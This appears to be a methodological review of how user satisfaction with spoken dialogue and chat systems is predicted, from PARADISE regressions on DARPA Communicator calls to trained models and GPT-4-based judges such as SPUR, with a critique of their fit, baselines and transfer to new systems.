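The weights in the 1997 paper came from invented callers, but Communicator, a DARPA programme, later produced weights from hundreds of real ones. Research groups in the programme built telephone systems for planning trips. In June 2000, recruited callers used nine of these systems to plan assigned trips and a few of their own. After each call, they rated the system from 1 to 5 on five questions from the PARADISE survey, about the system's voice, how easy the task was, whether they knew what to say, whether the system behaved as expected and whether they would use it in future. The five ratings add up to a satisfaction score between 5 and 25.

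Walker, Passonneau and Boland, in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*, fitted a formula to 662 of these calls. Annotators had noted whether each caller completed the assigned trip, a different trip or none. A different trip was a separate category because some callers seemed to have settled for one after the system repeatedly misheard them. The table gives the weights on z-scores, first for the standard measures alone and then with counts of what the system did during the call.

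| Measure | Standard measures only | With counts added |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Word accuracy | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Call duration | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| Length of the system's turns | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Eight counts of dialogue acts | | 0.05 to 0.11 each |
| Variation accounted for | 37% | 42% |

A call one standard deviation above average on completion has a predicted satisfaction score 0.45 standard deviations above average, if the other measures are equal. Completion has more than twice the weight of word accuracy. The four measures leave 63 percent of the variation in satisfaction unexplained, which includes the noise in single ratings and anything the measures missed.

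### Counting what the system did

A dialogue act is the purpose of an utterance, such as asking for a date, offering a flight or apologising. The Communicator systems built their sentences from templates, so a program could label every system utterance by matching it against stored patterns. Walker and colleagues counted the acts in each call and added the counts to the regression.

Most of the counts that helped were landmarks, which show how far a call got. A system asks "are you returning to Dallas?" only after it has understood the first leg of the trip, and it acknowledges a rental car only after the caller has accepted a flight. Callers who get that far and then fail should be less unhappy than those who never get their destination across, but the completion label puts both in the same group. The changes in the other weights fit this reading. A call can be long because the caller got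 through many steps or because things kept going wrong. Once the landmarks account for the steps completed, the remaining length mostly reflects trouble, and the weight on duration doubles.

This also limits the advice a developer can take from the weights. The count of price announcements has a weight of 0.11, but quoting the price more often is unlikely to make callers more satisfied. Explicit confirmations, such as "You will depart on September 1st. Is that correct?", also have a weight of 0.11. Walker and colleagues read this as a preference for explicit over implicit confirmation, but were unsure how general it was. The systems that used explicit confirmation mostly gathered all the details first and confirmed them together just before searching for flights. Reaching that question is therefore also a sign of progress through the call, so the weight may have little to do with how callers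 like to confirm things.

### Why long system turns go with higher ratings

The positive weight on the length of the system's turns is odd, since few callers enjoy long turns. Walker and colleagues suspected that flight descriptions were longer than other turns, so a high average only meant that the system had enough information to offer flights. They removed turn length from the formula to see whether the amount of flight information would replace it as a predictor. It did not, and the fit got worse, so they left the weight unexplained.

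Sanders and Le (2004), in *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator*, noticed that the systems normally read out the whole itinerary once the caller had completed the task. They left out words per system turn when predicting task completion, because long turns were a result of success. The readback could also explain part of the weight on words per system turn in the satisfaction formula, but it can't easily explain all of it, because the formula already includes completion.

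Turn length may also stand in for particular systems. Average satisfaction differed significantly among the nine, and if a popular system happened to speak in long turns, the weight on turn length would include the effect of whatever else callers liked about it. The weight has a p-value below 0.001, but that treats the 662 calls as independent, when they come from only nine systems. A developer can check by subtracting each system's average ratings and metrics from those of its calls before fitting. If the weight disappears, it reflected differences between systems, whereas if longer turns still go with higher ratings, the relationship holds among calls to the same system.

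### The 2001 trial and its different weights

The second trial ran for six months in 2001, with eight systems and 1,242 calls. In *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues describe a design closer to real use. Every caller was a frequent traveller who used the same system for several calls, and many trips had several legs, a hotel and a rental car. The researchers fitted a separate formula to each year's calls. They used sentence errors instead of word errors, so the figures for 2000 differ slightly from those above.

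| Measure | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Sentences recognised correctly | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Call duration | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Length of the system's turns | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Caller and system speaking at once | | −0.15 |
| Words per caller turn | | 0.04 |
| Variation accounted for | 38% | 27% |

Walker and colleagues emphasise that the four measures in the 2000 formula are also the four most important in 2001. But the weights differ enough in size to change a developer's decision about whether to release a new version. If a new version raised completion by one standard deviation and made calls one standard deviation longer, the 2000 weights would predict a gain in satisfaction of 0.43 − 0.15 = 0.28 standard deviations, while the 2001 weights would predict a loss of 0.12.

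The researchers attribute the poorer fit to more varied tasks and callers, and suggest that duration mattered more because completion had improved. The spread of call lengths probably contributed too, since complex trips took longer and the weight on a z-scored measure grows when the measure varies more. Annotators judged completion in 2000, but the 2001 measure came largely from the callers' own reports. The weight on completion fell in 2001, although one would expect it to rise because callers reported success and satisfaction on the same survey.

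### Word error rate and satisfaction

Some people in the programme had believed that differences in speech recognition would explain most of the differences between systems. Sanders and Le tested this on both years' calls. They measured satisfaction only by whether the caller would like to use the system regularly, because they doubted that all five questions concerned satisfaction. In 2001, for instance, each caller used only one system, yet the same caller's answers about how easy it was to understand changed from call to call.

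In the 2001 calls, willingness to use the system stayed nearly constant up to a word error rate of about 35 percent, a range that included 80 percent of the calls, and fell above that. Task completion, as judged by annotators, had no such flat range. Each 10-point increase in word error rate was associated with a completion rate 6.7 points lower in 2001 and 9.1 points lower in 2000.

Callers may have cared about errors even over the flat stretch. In 2001, the average answer to the question about regular use was 2.99 among callers who completed the task and 2.02 among the others. Raising the error rate from zero to 35 percent would lower completion by about 23 points, which would lower the average answer by only about 0.2. That slope would be hard to see on a graph because the answers had a standard deviation of 1.44. Errors that lose the operator many bookings can therefore leave average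 satisfaction nearly unchanged.

Sanders and Le also selected calls so that every system had the same average error rate, about 21 percent. The systems still differed in completion and satisfaction. Counting errors only on important words, such as cities and dates, predicted neither outcome better than the ordinary word error rate did.

Callers' opinions at the same error rate could also differ between years. At any given error rate up to 30 percent, callers in 2001 completed more tasks than callers in 2000 but were less willing to use the systems regularly. Yet Walker and colleagues found that the sum of all five ratings rose between the two years on round trips, the most comparable tasks. Frequent travellers with complicated trips may want more from a service before they would use it regularly.

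Calls with many recognition errors may also differ from other calls in other ways, such as the caller's accent or patience. *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments* (Engelbrecht and Möller, 2007) analyses two experiments that largely avoid this problem because the experimenters set the error rate. A hidden person transcribed what the user said, and the experimenters corrupted the transcript by a chosen amount. In the first experiment, 28 people used a voice-controlled home system. Ratings changed little until word accuracy dropped below 73 percent, then fell quickly. In the second, 40 people used a restaurant guide by telephone, and ratings fell once accuracy dropped below about 80 percent.

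In all three datasets, the curve of satisfaction against word error rate bends somewhere between 20 and 35 percent. A linear formula gives word accuracy a single weight, averaged over the flat and steep parts of the curve, so the weight depends on how many calls fall beyond the bend. As recognisers improve, fewer calls fall there, so the weight shrinks even if badly garbled calls bother callers as much as before.

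### A regression tree tested on new calls

R-squared on the calls used for fitting overstates how well a formula will predict new ones. Hastie, Prasad and Walker, in *Automatic Evaluation*, therefore fitted a regression tree to a random 80 percent of the calls in the 2001 data and predicted satisfaction for the other 248. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores for each way they determined task success in the held-out calls.

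| Measures available to the tree, besides success | Success from callers' reports | Success predicted from logs |
|---|---|---|
| Logged measures such as time, turns and type of phone | 0.595 | 0.459 |
| The same, plus word and sentence errors from transcripts | 0.607 | 0.476 |
| The same logged measures, plus dialogue acts | 0.614 | 0.484 |

Dialogue acts did slightly better than transcripts, and software can label them without anyone transcribing the calls. But adding them raised held-out R-squared only from 0.355 to 0.377.

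The abstract gives 0.614 as the result with a fully automatic measure of success, but the detailed results show that this figure relies on callers' reports. The fully automatic figure is 0.484, which corresponds to 23 percent of the variation. Hastie and colleagues predicted success from the logs with a second tree, which was right for 85 percent of calls. Its main predictors were an acknowledged booking and questions about hotels and cars. They fitted the satisfaction tree with callers' reports and used the predicted label only for testing. Fitting it with the predicted label might have recovered some of the loss.

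The tree splits first on task completion and, as Hastie and colleagues interpret it, penalises long calls only when the trip was simple. This fits the earlier finding that length can be a sign of progress. A linear formula would need an extra weight for each such combination.

The test is still easier than predicting ratings for a new system. About 290 people made the 1,242 calls, so a random split puts calls by the same person in both the training and test data. All eight systems also appear in both. The tree could learn links between a particular system's behavior and its ratings that would not help with a ninth system.

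### Testing a formula on another system

PARADISE was originally intended, in part, to compare systems that do different tasks, and *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, by Walker, Litman and colleagues, presented two case studies. The AT&T group then tested whether its formulas carried over. In *Developing and Testing General Models of Spoken Dialogue System Peformance*, Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000) fitted linear and tree models to some calls and tested them on others, using different systems, experimental conditions and groups of users. They reported that the models generalised well across two systems and called them a first approximation to a general model of usability. In *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000) extended the tests to three systems.

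Later researchers have described these results differently. Engelbrecht, Ketabdar and Möller (2010), in *Improving Cross Database Prediction of Dialogue Quality Using Mixture of Experts*, cite them as evidence that prediction across systems is possible without much loss. Forbes-Riley and Litman (2006), in *Modelling User Satisfaction and Student Learning in a Spoken Dialogue Tutoring System*, cite them for a low R-squared on a new system, and Litman co-wrote the cited work. The two descriptions are compatible if the fit was modest to begin with. Seminar notes by Bruninghaus, Soller, Bell and others quote a fit of 55 percent for the email system, ELVIS. One seminar participant thought the tests across systems showed equally poor prediction, not success.

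According to the same notes, the AT&T group expected measures of dialogue quality to carry over better than measures of efficiency. This makes sense when quality is measured as a proportion, because recognising 90% of words means much the same in an email service as in a train service, whereas five minutes is long for checking email and short for booking a holiday. Another participant suggested adjusting call length to account for the task, as kappa adjusts success for chance. For example, a developer could divide the length of each call by the shortest time anyone has taken to complete the same task.

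Other groups found larger losses in predictive accuracy. In *Towards generic quality prediction models for spoken dialogue systems* (Möller, 2005), changing either the user group or the system's configuration significantly affected how well the formulas predicted ratings. Forbes-Riley and Litman studied an automated physics tutor that discussed students' written answers aloud. One group of 28 students heard a recorded human voice, and another 29 heard a synthetic one. They had 25 measures for each student, including word error rate, time on task and the number of correct answers. They fitted a formula to one group and tested it on the other, then repeated the test between random halves of the same group.

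| Fitted to | R-squared | Measures kept | Tested on | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded voice | 0.274 | Incorrect answers, essays written | Synthetic voice | 0.001 |
| Synthetic voice | 0.068 | Tutor's words per turn | Recorded voice | 0.018 |
| Recorded, first half | 0.335 | Ratio of partly correct to incorrect answers | Second half | 0.137 |
| Recorded, second half | 0.443 | Student turns | First half | 0.079 |
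| Synthetic, first half | 0.455 | Ratio of student to tutor turns | Second half | 0.051 |
| Synthetic, second half | 0.685 | Tutor's and student's words per turn, correct answers | First half | 0.227 |

A formula that accounted for 27 percent of the variation with one voice accounted for almost none with the other. Even halves of the same group produced different lists of measures, which suggests that the groups were too small to identify what students cared about. Each student also filled in one survey after five conversations, so the survey might not reveal a bad conversation among good ones. Formulas for the students' test scores carried over much better, with R-squared values of 0.636 and 0.472 on the other group. But those formulas always include the score on a test taken before the tutoring, which would help predict the later score with almost any tutor.

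### When a human does the listening

In nearly all these trials, speech recognition errors caused much of the trouble. Hajdinjak and Mihelič removed them from their two weather-service trials by having a hidden person understand the callers, a set-up that researchers call a Wizard-of-Oz experiment. That person also chose the replies in the first experiment, and the new dialogue manager chose them in the second. After the removal of outliers, the formulas for the sum of all eight answers were:

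- First experiment (R-squared 0.58): −0.69 × replies that no data was available − 0.16 × replies steering the user to data that was available
- Second experiment (R-squared 0.26): −0.30 × share of the system's moves that checked earlier information + 0.18 × kappa − 0.23 × average time to complete a task

All terms are z-scores. The formulas share no measures, even though the service, the survey and the list of 25 candidates were the same. In the first experiment, the number of "no data" replies was also the strongest predictor of five of the eight individual answers. In the second, it was not a significant predictor of any of those five. Hajdinjak and Mihelič attribute the change to the new dialogue manager, which consistently directed callers to weather information it did have, so "no data" replies bothered them less. If they are right, the first formula reflected a real fault in the system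 and stopped applying once that fault was fixed.

Engelbrecht and colleagues describe a similar effect from their earlier work, where the aspect of a system that determined users' ratings changed with the number of understanding errors. Users seem to judge a system mainly on its worst problem. A developer who uses a formula to find and fix that problem can expect the next formula to look different.

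*PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, 2011) applied the regression to telephone calls between librarians and people requesting books. Measures of task success and dialogue cost alone did not predict satisfaction well. Two other measures helped somewhat. One was how often the two people's turns overlapped in parts of the call that were not about the request, which Passonneau and colleagues took as a sign of rapport. The other was the number of requests that named no particular book, which reflected how often the librarian turned a vague request into a specific title. In the Communicator calls of 2001, by contrast, overlapping speech went with lower satisfaction. Overlaps can come from people chatting or from a machine interrupting the caller, so the same count can indicate opposite experiences.

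### How much fit chance gives

Some of the differences between formulas come from chance. Suppose a developer replaces every measure with random numbers and fits the formula anyway. The ratings of n users have n − 1 independent ways to vary around their average. A column of random numbers accounts for the share of one of these, on average, or 1/(n − 1). With k random columns in the formula:

expected R-squared = k / (n − 1)

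Even if no measure is related to satisfaction, a fitted formula will appear to explain some of the variation by chance. The expected share is the number of measures divided by one less than the number of users or calls. With Hajdinjak and Mihelič's 25 candidate measures and 76 users, this is 25/75, so a formula with all 25 would appear to explain a third of the variation on average. In the Communicator trial, four measures and 662 calls give 4/661, less than 1 percent, so chance cannot explain a fit of 37 percent.

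Hajdinjak and Mihelič kept only the two or three best-fitting of the 25 measures, but the best of many random measures would also fit better than average. With 68 users, the best three of 25 random measures would account for roughly 8, 5 and 4 percent of the variation, or about 17 percent together. In the second experiment, the fit with all users included was 18 percent. It was higher without the outliers, but removing ratings that a formula can't predict raises the fit of random measures too. So the second experiment provides little evidence that its three predictors matter. The first is more convincing, because its fit was 44 percent before removing outliers, while the best two of 25 random measures would account for about 12 percent with 76 users. These estimates for random measures are rough and probably a little high, because many of the 25 actual measures overlap.

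The same calculation helps explain the tutoring results. In a group of 14 students, the best single measure out of 25 random ones has an R-squared of about 0.37. The three single-measure formulas that Forbes-Riley and Litman fitted to half-groups reached 0.335, 0.443 and 0.455. These formulas failed on the other halves, as one would expect if most of the measures had been selected by chance.

It can also inflate gains from additional measures. Walker and colleagues considered at least 23 counts of dialogue acts in the 2000 data. If all of them had been random and stayed in the formula, they would have added about 2 points to the 37 percent. The formula gained 5 points with only eight counts, so some of the gain was probably real.

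Most statistical software reports an adjusted R-squared, which subtracts the expected contribution of chance. But it accounts only for the measures left in the formula, not for the chance involved in choosing them. A better check is to shuffle the ratings randomly among the users and repeat the whole procedure, including choosing the measures and removing outliers. Doing this a thousand times shows how high R-squared gets by chance.

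### Holding out whole users and whole systems

Shuffling tests whether a formula captures a real pattern in the existing data. A developer has to test the formula on people and systems not used in the fitting to find out whether it will work elsewhere. Engelbrecht and Möller left out one user at a time, fitted the formula to everyone else, and predicted that user's ratings. R-squared fell from 0.580 to 0.202 in the home-control experiment and from 0.466 to 0.235 in the restaurant experiment.

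Holding out systems for testing also takes some care when the same people have called several of them. In 2000, NIST planned for each of 72 callers to call all nine systems, for a total of 648 calls.

1. Divide the callers into nine groups of eight.
2. Choose one system and one group. The test set is that group's eight calls to that system.
3. Fit the formula only to the other 64 callers' calls to the other eight systems, 512 in all. Leave out the remaining 128 calls, because each involves either a test caller or the test system.
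4. Do everything that uses the ratings within those 512 calls, including choosing measures and removing outliers. Take the means and standard deviations for the z-scores from the same calls.
5. Predict the eight test ratings and convert them back to the original scale.
6. Repeat for all 81 combinations of system and group, so that each call serves as a test exactly once.

The developer should then report the average error for each system separately. The 648 predictions cover only nine systems, and a formula that predicts well for eight of them but badly for the ninth could also do badly on a new system.

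Error on the rating scale is more informative than a correlation. If three users give 1, 2 and 3 and the formula predicts 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, but every prediction is two points too high. This can easily happen with a new system whose users are harder to please. R-squared computed from the errors (one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the ratings from their mean) is −5 here, so predicting the average rating for every user would have been much more accurate.

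A mean absolute error also needs a baseline for comparison. Engelbrecht and colleagues pooled calls from three sources, reduced the ratings to three levels (worse than fair, fair, and better than fair), and tested models on users left out of the fitting. Since 31 percent of the ratings were in the lowest level and 42 percent in the highest, always predicting "fair" would be off by 0.73 levels on average. The table compares this baseline with one type of model, a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the probability of each rating from the call's features.

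| Calls used for fitting | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None, always predicting "fair" | | 0.73 |
| 45 calls to three transport services | −0.24 | 1.11 |
| 200 calls to a restaurant guide | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 196 sessions with a home-control system | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| All three sets | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The model fitted to 45 transport calls did much worse than the constant guess. The home-control model did best, but about 44 percent of the test calls came from the same home-control system, so its result overstates how well it transfers to new systems. A different type of model, which follows the order of events in the call, worked best when fitted to all the data pooled together, with an error of 0.60. Combining several models by voting reduced the error to 0.57 at best. Engelbrecht and colleagues judged these results too weak for practical use, though they thought data from a few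 more systems might solve the problem.

Predictions of averages are more accurate because the noise in single ratings cancels out. In both of Engelbrecht and Möller's experiments, the average predicted ratings at each level of word accuracy led to the same conclusion as the real ones, even for held-out users. The predictions also reproduced the sharp drop in ratings for a synthetic voice in the restaurant guide, but not the difference between two human voices. However, the fitting data included all the levels and voices, so this was a test on new users only.

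Treating predicted ratings as real ones can also make a difference look more certain than it is. In the restaurant guide, real ratings of explicit and implicit confirmation hardly differed (p = 0.89), but with predicted ratings p was 0.08, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Predictions lack most of the personal variation in real ratings, so a small difference stands out more. A significance test on predictions should also allow for the uncertainty in the formula.

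### Which predictors recur

The next table lists the measures that survived selection in the formulas for which the full list is known.

| Data | Task success | Recognition accuracy | Time | Other measures kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicator 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Length of system turns |
| Communicator 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Length of system turns, overlaps, words per caller turn |
| Weather service, person choosing replies | No | Not applicable | No | "No data" replies, steering to available data |
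| Weather service, automatic replies | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Checking questions |
| Tutor, recorded voice | Everyone finished | No | No | Incorrect answers, essays |
| Tutor, synthetic voice | Everyone finished | No | No | Tutor's words per turn |

Task success and recognition accuracy recur as predictors of satisfaction in the telephone systems with automatic recognition. Walker and colleagues said that the Communicator results for both matched earlier PARADISE experiments, and Hajdinjak and Mihelič described recognition as the exceptional predictor in that work. Task success can't get a weight if it never varies, as with the tutor, whose students all finished. It also varied little in the weather experiments, where it remained in only one of the two formulas. When success varies this little, a missing weight is weak evidence that users don't care about it.

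Time has a negative weight wherever it remains in the formula, ranging from −0.15 to −0.44, and the 2001 tree suggests that the size depends on how much the caller was trying to do. The length of the system's turns appears in both Communicator formulas and in one of the tutor's, but nobody has tested an explanation for this that holds up. Counts tied to a particular service, such as "no data" replies or essays, had some of the largest weights in their own data but have not recurred in other systems.

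A developer building a new system can therefore reuse the list of measures to log, starting with success and recognition accuracy. Fitting the weights requires new ratings from that system's users, collected again after each major fault is fixed.

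## Predicting satisfaction with trained models and language-model judges

PARADISE formulas transfer badly partly because the same count can come from a good conversation or a bad one, as overlapping speech did in the library calls and the Communicator calls. A model that uses the order of events, or the words themselves, may be able to tell the two apart. Developers still fit it to rated conversations to predict a rating, but it has far more inputs than a regression on four measures, so they can't easily see how much a failed task affects the prediction. It also tends to need more rated conversations. Few users leave ratings, so many developers train on annotators' ratings instead.

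### From event logs to text

Interaction Quality, a scheme by Schmitt and Ultes, replaced the user's single rating at the end of a call with experts' ratings of every exchange, from 1 to 5. Their 2012 dataset contains 347 calls to a bus-information service, with 9,083 rated exchanges. Models then learned to predict the ratings from the logs of the speech recogniser, the language-understanding component and the dialogue manager.

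Experts who rate this way have to keep the whole conversation in mind and work out what the caller wants. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) reports that annotators agreed less when a conversation moved between services, for example from booking a film to checking the weather. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation* (2019), from the same group at Amazon, had already introduced a simpler scheme, Response Quality, in which annotators rate each turn independently.

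Jiang, Hassan Awadallah and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants*, predicted users' own ratings. Sixty interns at a technology company each did ten tasks with Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, such as texting a colleague or checking an exchange rate, and rated each one. For tasks that used the phone's functions, the researchers reduced each session to a sequence of actions. A successful phone call might become the sequence command, request for confirmation, yes, execution. From the satisfied sessions they estimated how likely each action is to follow the two before it, and they did the same for the dissatisfied sessions. They then labeled a new session satisfied or dissatisfied, depending on which set of estimates made its whole sequence more probable.

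For example, suppose a sequence has a probability of 0.020 among satisfied sessions and 0.005 among dissatisfied ones. If satisfied and dissatisfied sessions are equally common, the odds are 4 to 1 that the user was satisfied. If dissatisfied sessions are five times as common, the odds fall to 4 to 5 and the predicted label changes to dissatisfied. This kind of predictor therefore depends on how common dissatisfaction is as well as on what happened in the session.

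The Cortana model reached an average F-measure of 0.79 on 300 sessions. The F-measure, or F1, combines precision (the share of sessions given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of sessions deserving the label that get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Jiang and colleagues chose the cut-off between "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" separately for each type of task, so that the two groups were about equal in size. Balanced groups are sensible for comparing models, but in live use one group is usually much larger. They also split the sessions at random, so the same person's sessions could appear in both training and test data.

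Bodigutla and colleagues used both the text and the logs of 3,129 Alexa conversations across 28 services, with users ranging from novices to regulars. A pre-trained model converts each user request and system reply into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for sentences with similar meanings. The other inputs include the recogniser's confidence, the number of seconds before the next request, and how closely the next request paraphrases the current one. A neural network processes the turns in both directions and predicts a rating for each turn and one for the whole conversation.

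The turn ratings came from experts and the conversation ratings from the users. Because users' ratings are noisier, the training procedure learns how much to rely on each kind by minimising

turn error / (2σₜ²) + conversation error / (2σ_c²) + log σₜ + log σ_c

where the errors are average squared errors and the two σ values are learned along with the network. A larger σ makes its error count less, but the log term stops it from growing without limit. The best value of σ² equals the error itself, so if the network's error on users' ratings is four times its error on experts' ratings, the users' ratings get a quarter of the weight. This makes training more stable, but it gives less weight to the opinions that the model is meant to predict.

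The predicted conversation ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. A model using hand-made features reached 0.63, and a simpler neural network 0.43. Amazon Science's *Automatically assessing conversations with Alexa* describes the gain over the simpler network as 27 percent greater accuracy, but 0.27 is the difference between the two correlations. Measured by R-squared, the share of variation in ratings explained rose from 18 to 49 percent.

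### A large set of annotators' labels

*Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* introduced USS, a dataset that gave researchers far more labels. Its annotators rated 6,800 conversations from five existing collections. The largest collection contains Chinese online-shopping enquiries, and the others cover bookings, general assistance and films. The researchers selected conversations that showed negative emotion, but 83 percent of the ratings were still 3, and fewer than 1 percent were 1 or 5.

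They trained several models on each collection and reported F1 for detecting dissatisfied turns, those rated 1 or 2. For comparison, a program that flags every turn as dissatisfied has a recall of 1 and a precision of q, the share of turns that are dissatisfied, so its F1 is 2q / (1 + q).

| Collection | Dissatisfied turns | F1, flagging every turn | F1, best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDDC (online shopping) | 9.1% | 0.17 | 0.19 |
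| SGD (virtual assistant) | 5.6% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| MultiWOZ (travel and bookings) | 5.9% | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ReDial (film recommendations) | 6.2% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| CCPE (film preferences) | 21.6% | 0.36 | 0.27 |

MultiWOZ is the only dataset where the best model clearly beats flagging every turn as dissatisfied. The rank correlations look much better, but one model with a Spearman correlation of 0.71 on CCPE had an F1 of only 0.004 for dissatisfied turns. When five ratings in six are identical, a rank correlation can depend heavily on how the software treats ties, so the F1 scores are the better guide.

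The models also transferred poorly between collections. When trained on one collection and tested on another, they had an average recall of 0.20 to 0.25 over the five rating levels, compared with 0.20 for a model that always gives the same rating.

### SPUR: a rubric learned from rated conversations

Language models can judge a conversation without being trained on thousands of labels, but they need criteria. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) presents SPUR, a three-step method in which GPT-4 derives the criteria from rated conversations.

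1. **Extraction.** GPT-4 receives a conversation that the user marked with a like or a dislike, and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It may answer that there were none.
2. **Summary.** GPT-4 condenses a batch of 100 of these reasons into a rubric of up to ten items. It then receives the next batch together with that rubric and writes a new one, and so on to the last batch. This produces one rubric for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction.
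3. **Scoring.** For a new conversation, GPT-4 answers yes or no to each of the 20 items. For each yes, it gives a score from 1 to 10 for how much the behaviour is likely to affect the user's satisfaction.

The final score is the sum of the satisfaction items minus the sum of the dissatisfaction items, and ranges from −100 to 100. Suppose a user thanks the assistant (8) and asks a curious follow-up question (6), but also has to repeat a request (5) and points out an error that the assistant ignores (7). The score is 14 − 12 = 2.

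A developer can see which items produced this score, which is harder with the Alexa network. But GPT-4 estimates how much each item contributes, whereas PARADISE fits its weights to users' ratings. Some items are also questionable as signs of satisfaction. The rubric for Bing Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, gives points for long conversations that cover several topics and for users showing no frustration. Someone who gets a good answer at once and leaves would earn few points. GPT-4 is also instructed to judge only the user's messages, with the assistant's replies as context, so a false answer that the user believed would not lower the score.

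Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on Copilot conversations with users' likes and dislikes, and on three USS collections with annotators' labels. They learned the rubrics from about 400 conversations for Copilot and between 58 and 84 for the others. The next table compares SPUR's accuracy with that of a baseline that always answers "satisfied". SPUR has only two labels, so the baseline leaves out neutral conversations.

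| Test set | Always "satisfied" | GPT-4 without a rubric | SPUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | about 70%? | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| MultiWOZ | 51.7% | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| SGD | 67.0% | 70.8% | 74.1% |
| ReDial | 64.0% | 58.2% | 68.7% |

The Copilot baseline is an inference. Lin and colleagues report F1 averaged over the labels, weighted by how common each label is. If a share p of the conversations has the most common label, always predicting that label gives an accuracy of p and a weighted F1 of 2p² / (1 + p). When p is 0.70, the weighted F1 is 0.58. Two of the weaker methods in the Copilot test have almost exactly these scores, which suggests that they gave nearly every conversation the same label. On ReDial, a judge with hand-written criteria scored 63.6 percent accuracy and an F1 of 0.495, compared with 64.0 percent and 0.499 for always answering "satisfied".

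SPUR beats the baseline on every dataset, but only by 5 to 10 points of accuracy. On Copilot, its weighted F1 is 0.754, compared with 0.733 for a linear regression on embeddings trained on the same number of conversations. The regression takes far less compute to run. With more training data, Lin and colleagues got their best results from a regression on both the 20 rubric scores and the embeddings.

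The rubric learned from Copilot did not work well on other datasets. Learning a new rubric for each one raised F1 by 20.8 percent on MultiWOZ, 9.5 percent on SGD and 9.2 percent on ReDial. If these are relative gains, the Copilot rubric scored about 0.49, 0.66 and 0.61. GPT-4 with no rubric scored 0.54, 0.72 and 0.57, so the Copilot rubric would have been worse than no rubric on MultiWOZ and SGD. The MultiWOZ rubric had 14 items that the Copilot one lacked, including failed bookings and having to compromise on a preference.

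Running GPT-4 on billions of conversations would be too expensive, so the researchers trained small classifiers to imitate its answers to two items, gratitude and negative feedback. In a week of live Copilot use, users gave more of their positive feedback through the thumb buttons and more of their negative feedback in their typed messages. Training a predictor only on thumbs therefore leaves some unhappy users out of the training data.

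### Later work on SPUR and other judges

*Speaking the Right Language* (2025), a study of how well an assistant's answers match the user's expertise, measures satisfaction with SPUR's score and cites Lin and colleagues for the human validation. Because the score stands in for users' own ratings, any error in SPUR carries over into the study's conclusions about users.

SPUR did much worse when another group ran it as a comparison. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) added a neutral label for conversations whose score fell within a chosen distance of zero. SPUR then scored 32 to 67 percent on MultiWOZ, SGD and ReDial, depending on the measure and the dataset, compared with 59 to 74 percent in the original paper. The two tests are not identical, but indifferent users are common, and a two-way label has no category for them.

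Other judges differ mainly in what they count as evidence. *BoRP* (2026), which predicts satisfaction from a language model's internal activations, uses a rubric based on the user's behaviour. A 5 requires explicit praise, a 4 includes users who carry on with related questions, and a 1 means insults or a complete rejection of the answer. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) has the model answer several specific questions, such as whether the number of exchanges suited the request, and one that begins "Imagine you are the user who had this conversation". The people who supplied its ratings answered the same question, so they were also imagining the user's view. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a model fitted to all users together tends to suppress minority preferences. Such a predictor could be accurate on average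 but consistently wrong about one group.

### Why one judge fits chat better than task dialogues

In *ChatChecker*, Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate whole conversations from 1 to 5 without giving it any rated examples. They compared its overall ratings with average human ratings on one set of everyday chat and three USS collections. The last column gives approximate 95 percent confidence intervals.

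| Dataset | Conversations | Spearman correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED-Dial (everyday chat) | 125 | 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.77 |
| MultiWOZ | 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.44 |
| SGD | 100 | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| JDDC | 100 | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.40 |

The three task results are too close to rank, but all are clearly below the chat result. Mayr and colleagues leave the cause open.

The narrow range of the USS ratings could account for much of the gap. If the judge's scores follow the human ratings in the same way on every dataset, with the same amount of scatter, then r / √(1 − r²) is proportional to the standard deviation of the human ratings. This ratio is 0.94 for chat and 0.28 for MultiWOZ, so range alone would explain the gap if the standard deviation of the MultiWOZ ratings were about 30 percent of that of the chat ratings. The turn ratings in MultiWOZ have a standard deviation of 0.34,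 so the chat ratings would need one of about 1.15, which is ordinary for a five-point scale. The conversation ratings may be more spread out than the turn ratings, so this shows only that range alone could be enough.

The results of Lin and colleagues suggest that the imbalance in ratings is not the only cause. They converted the MultiWOZ ratings into nearly equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied conversations, and GPT-4 without a rubric still did no better than always answering "satisfied". The annotators and the judge may have applied different standards. The USS annotators marked systems down for extra turns and gave a 3 when a system only partly satisfied a request. Mayr and colleagues had GPT-4o rate qualities they had chosen, such as task success, efficiency and naturalness. Giving the judge the annotators' scale would be an easy way to test this explanation.

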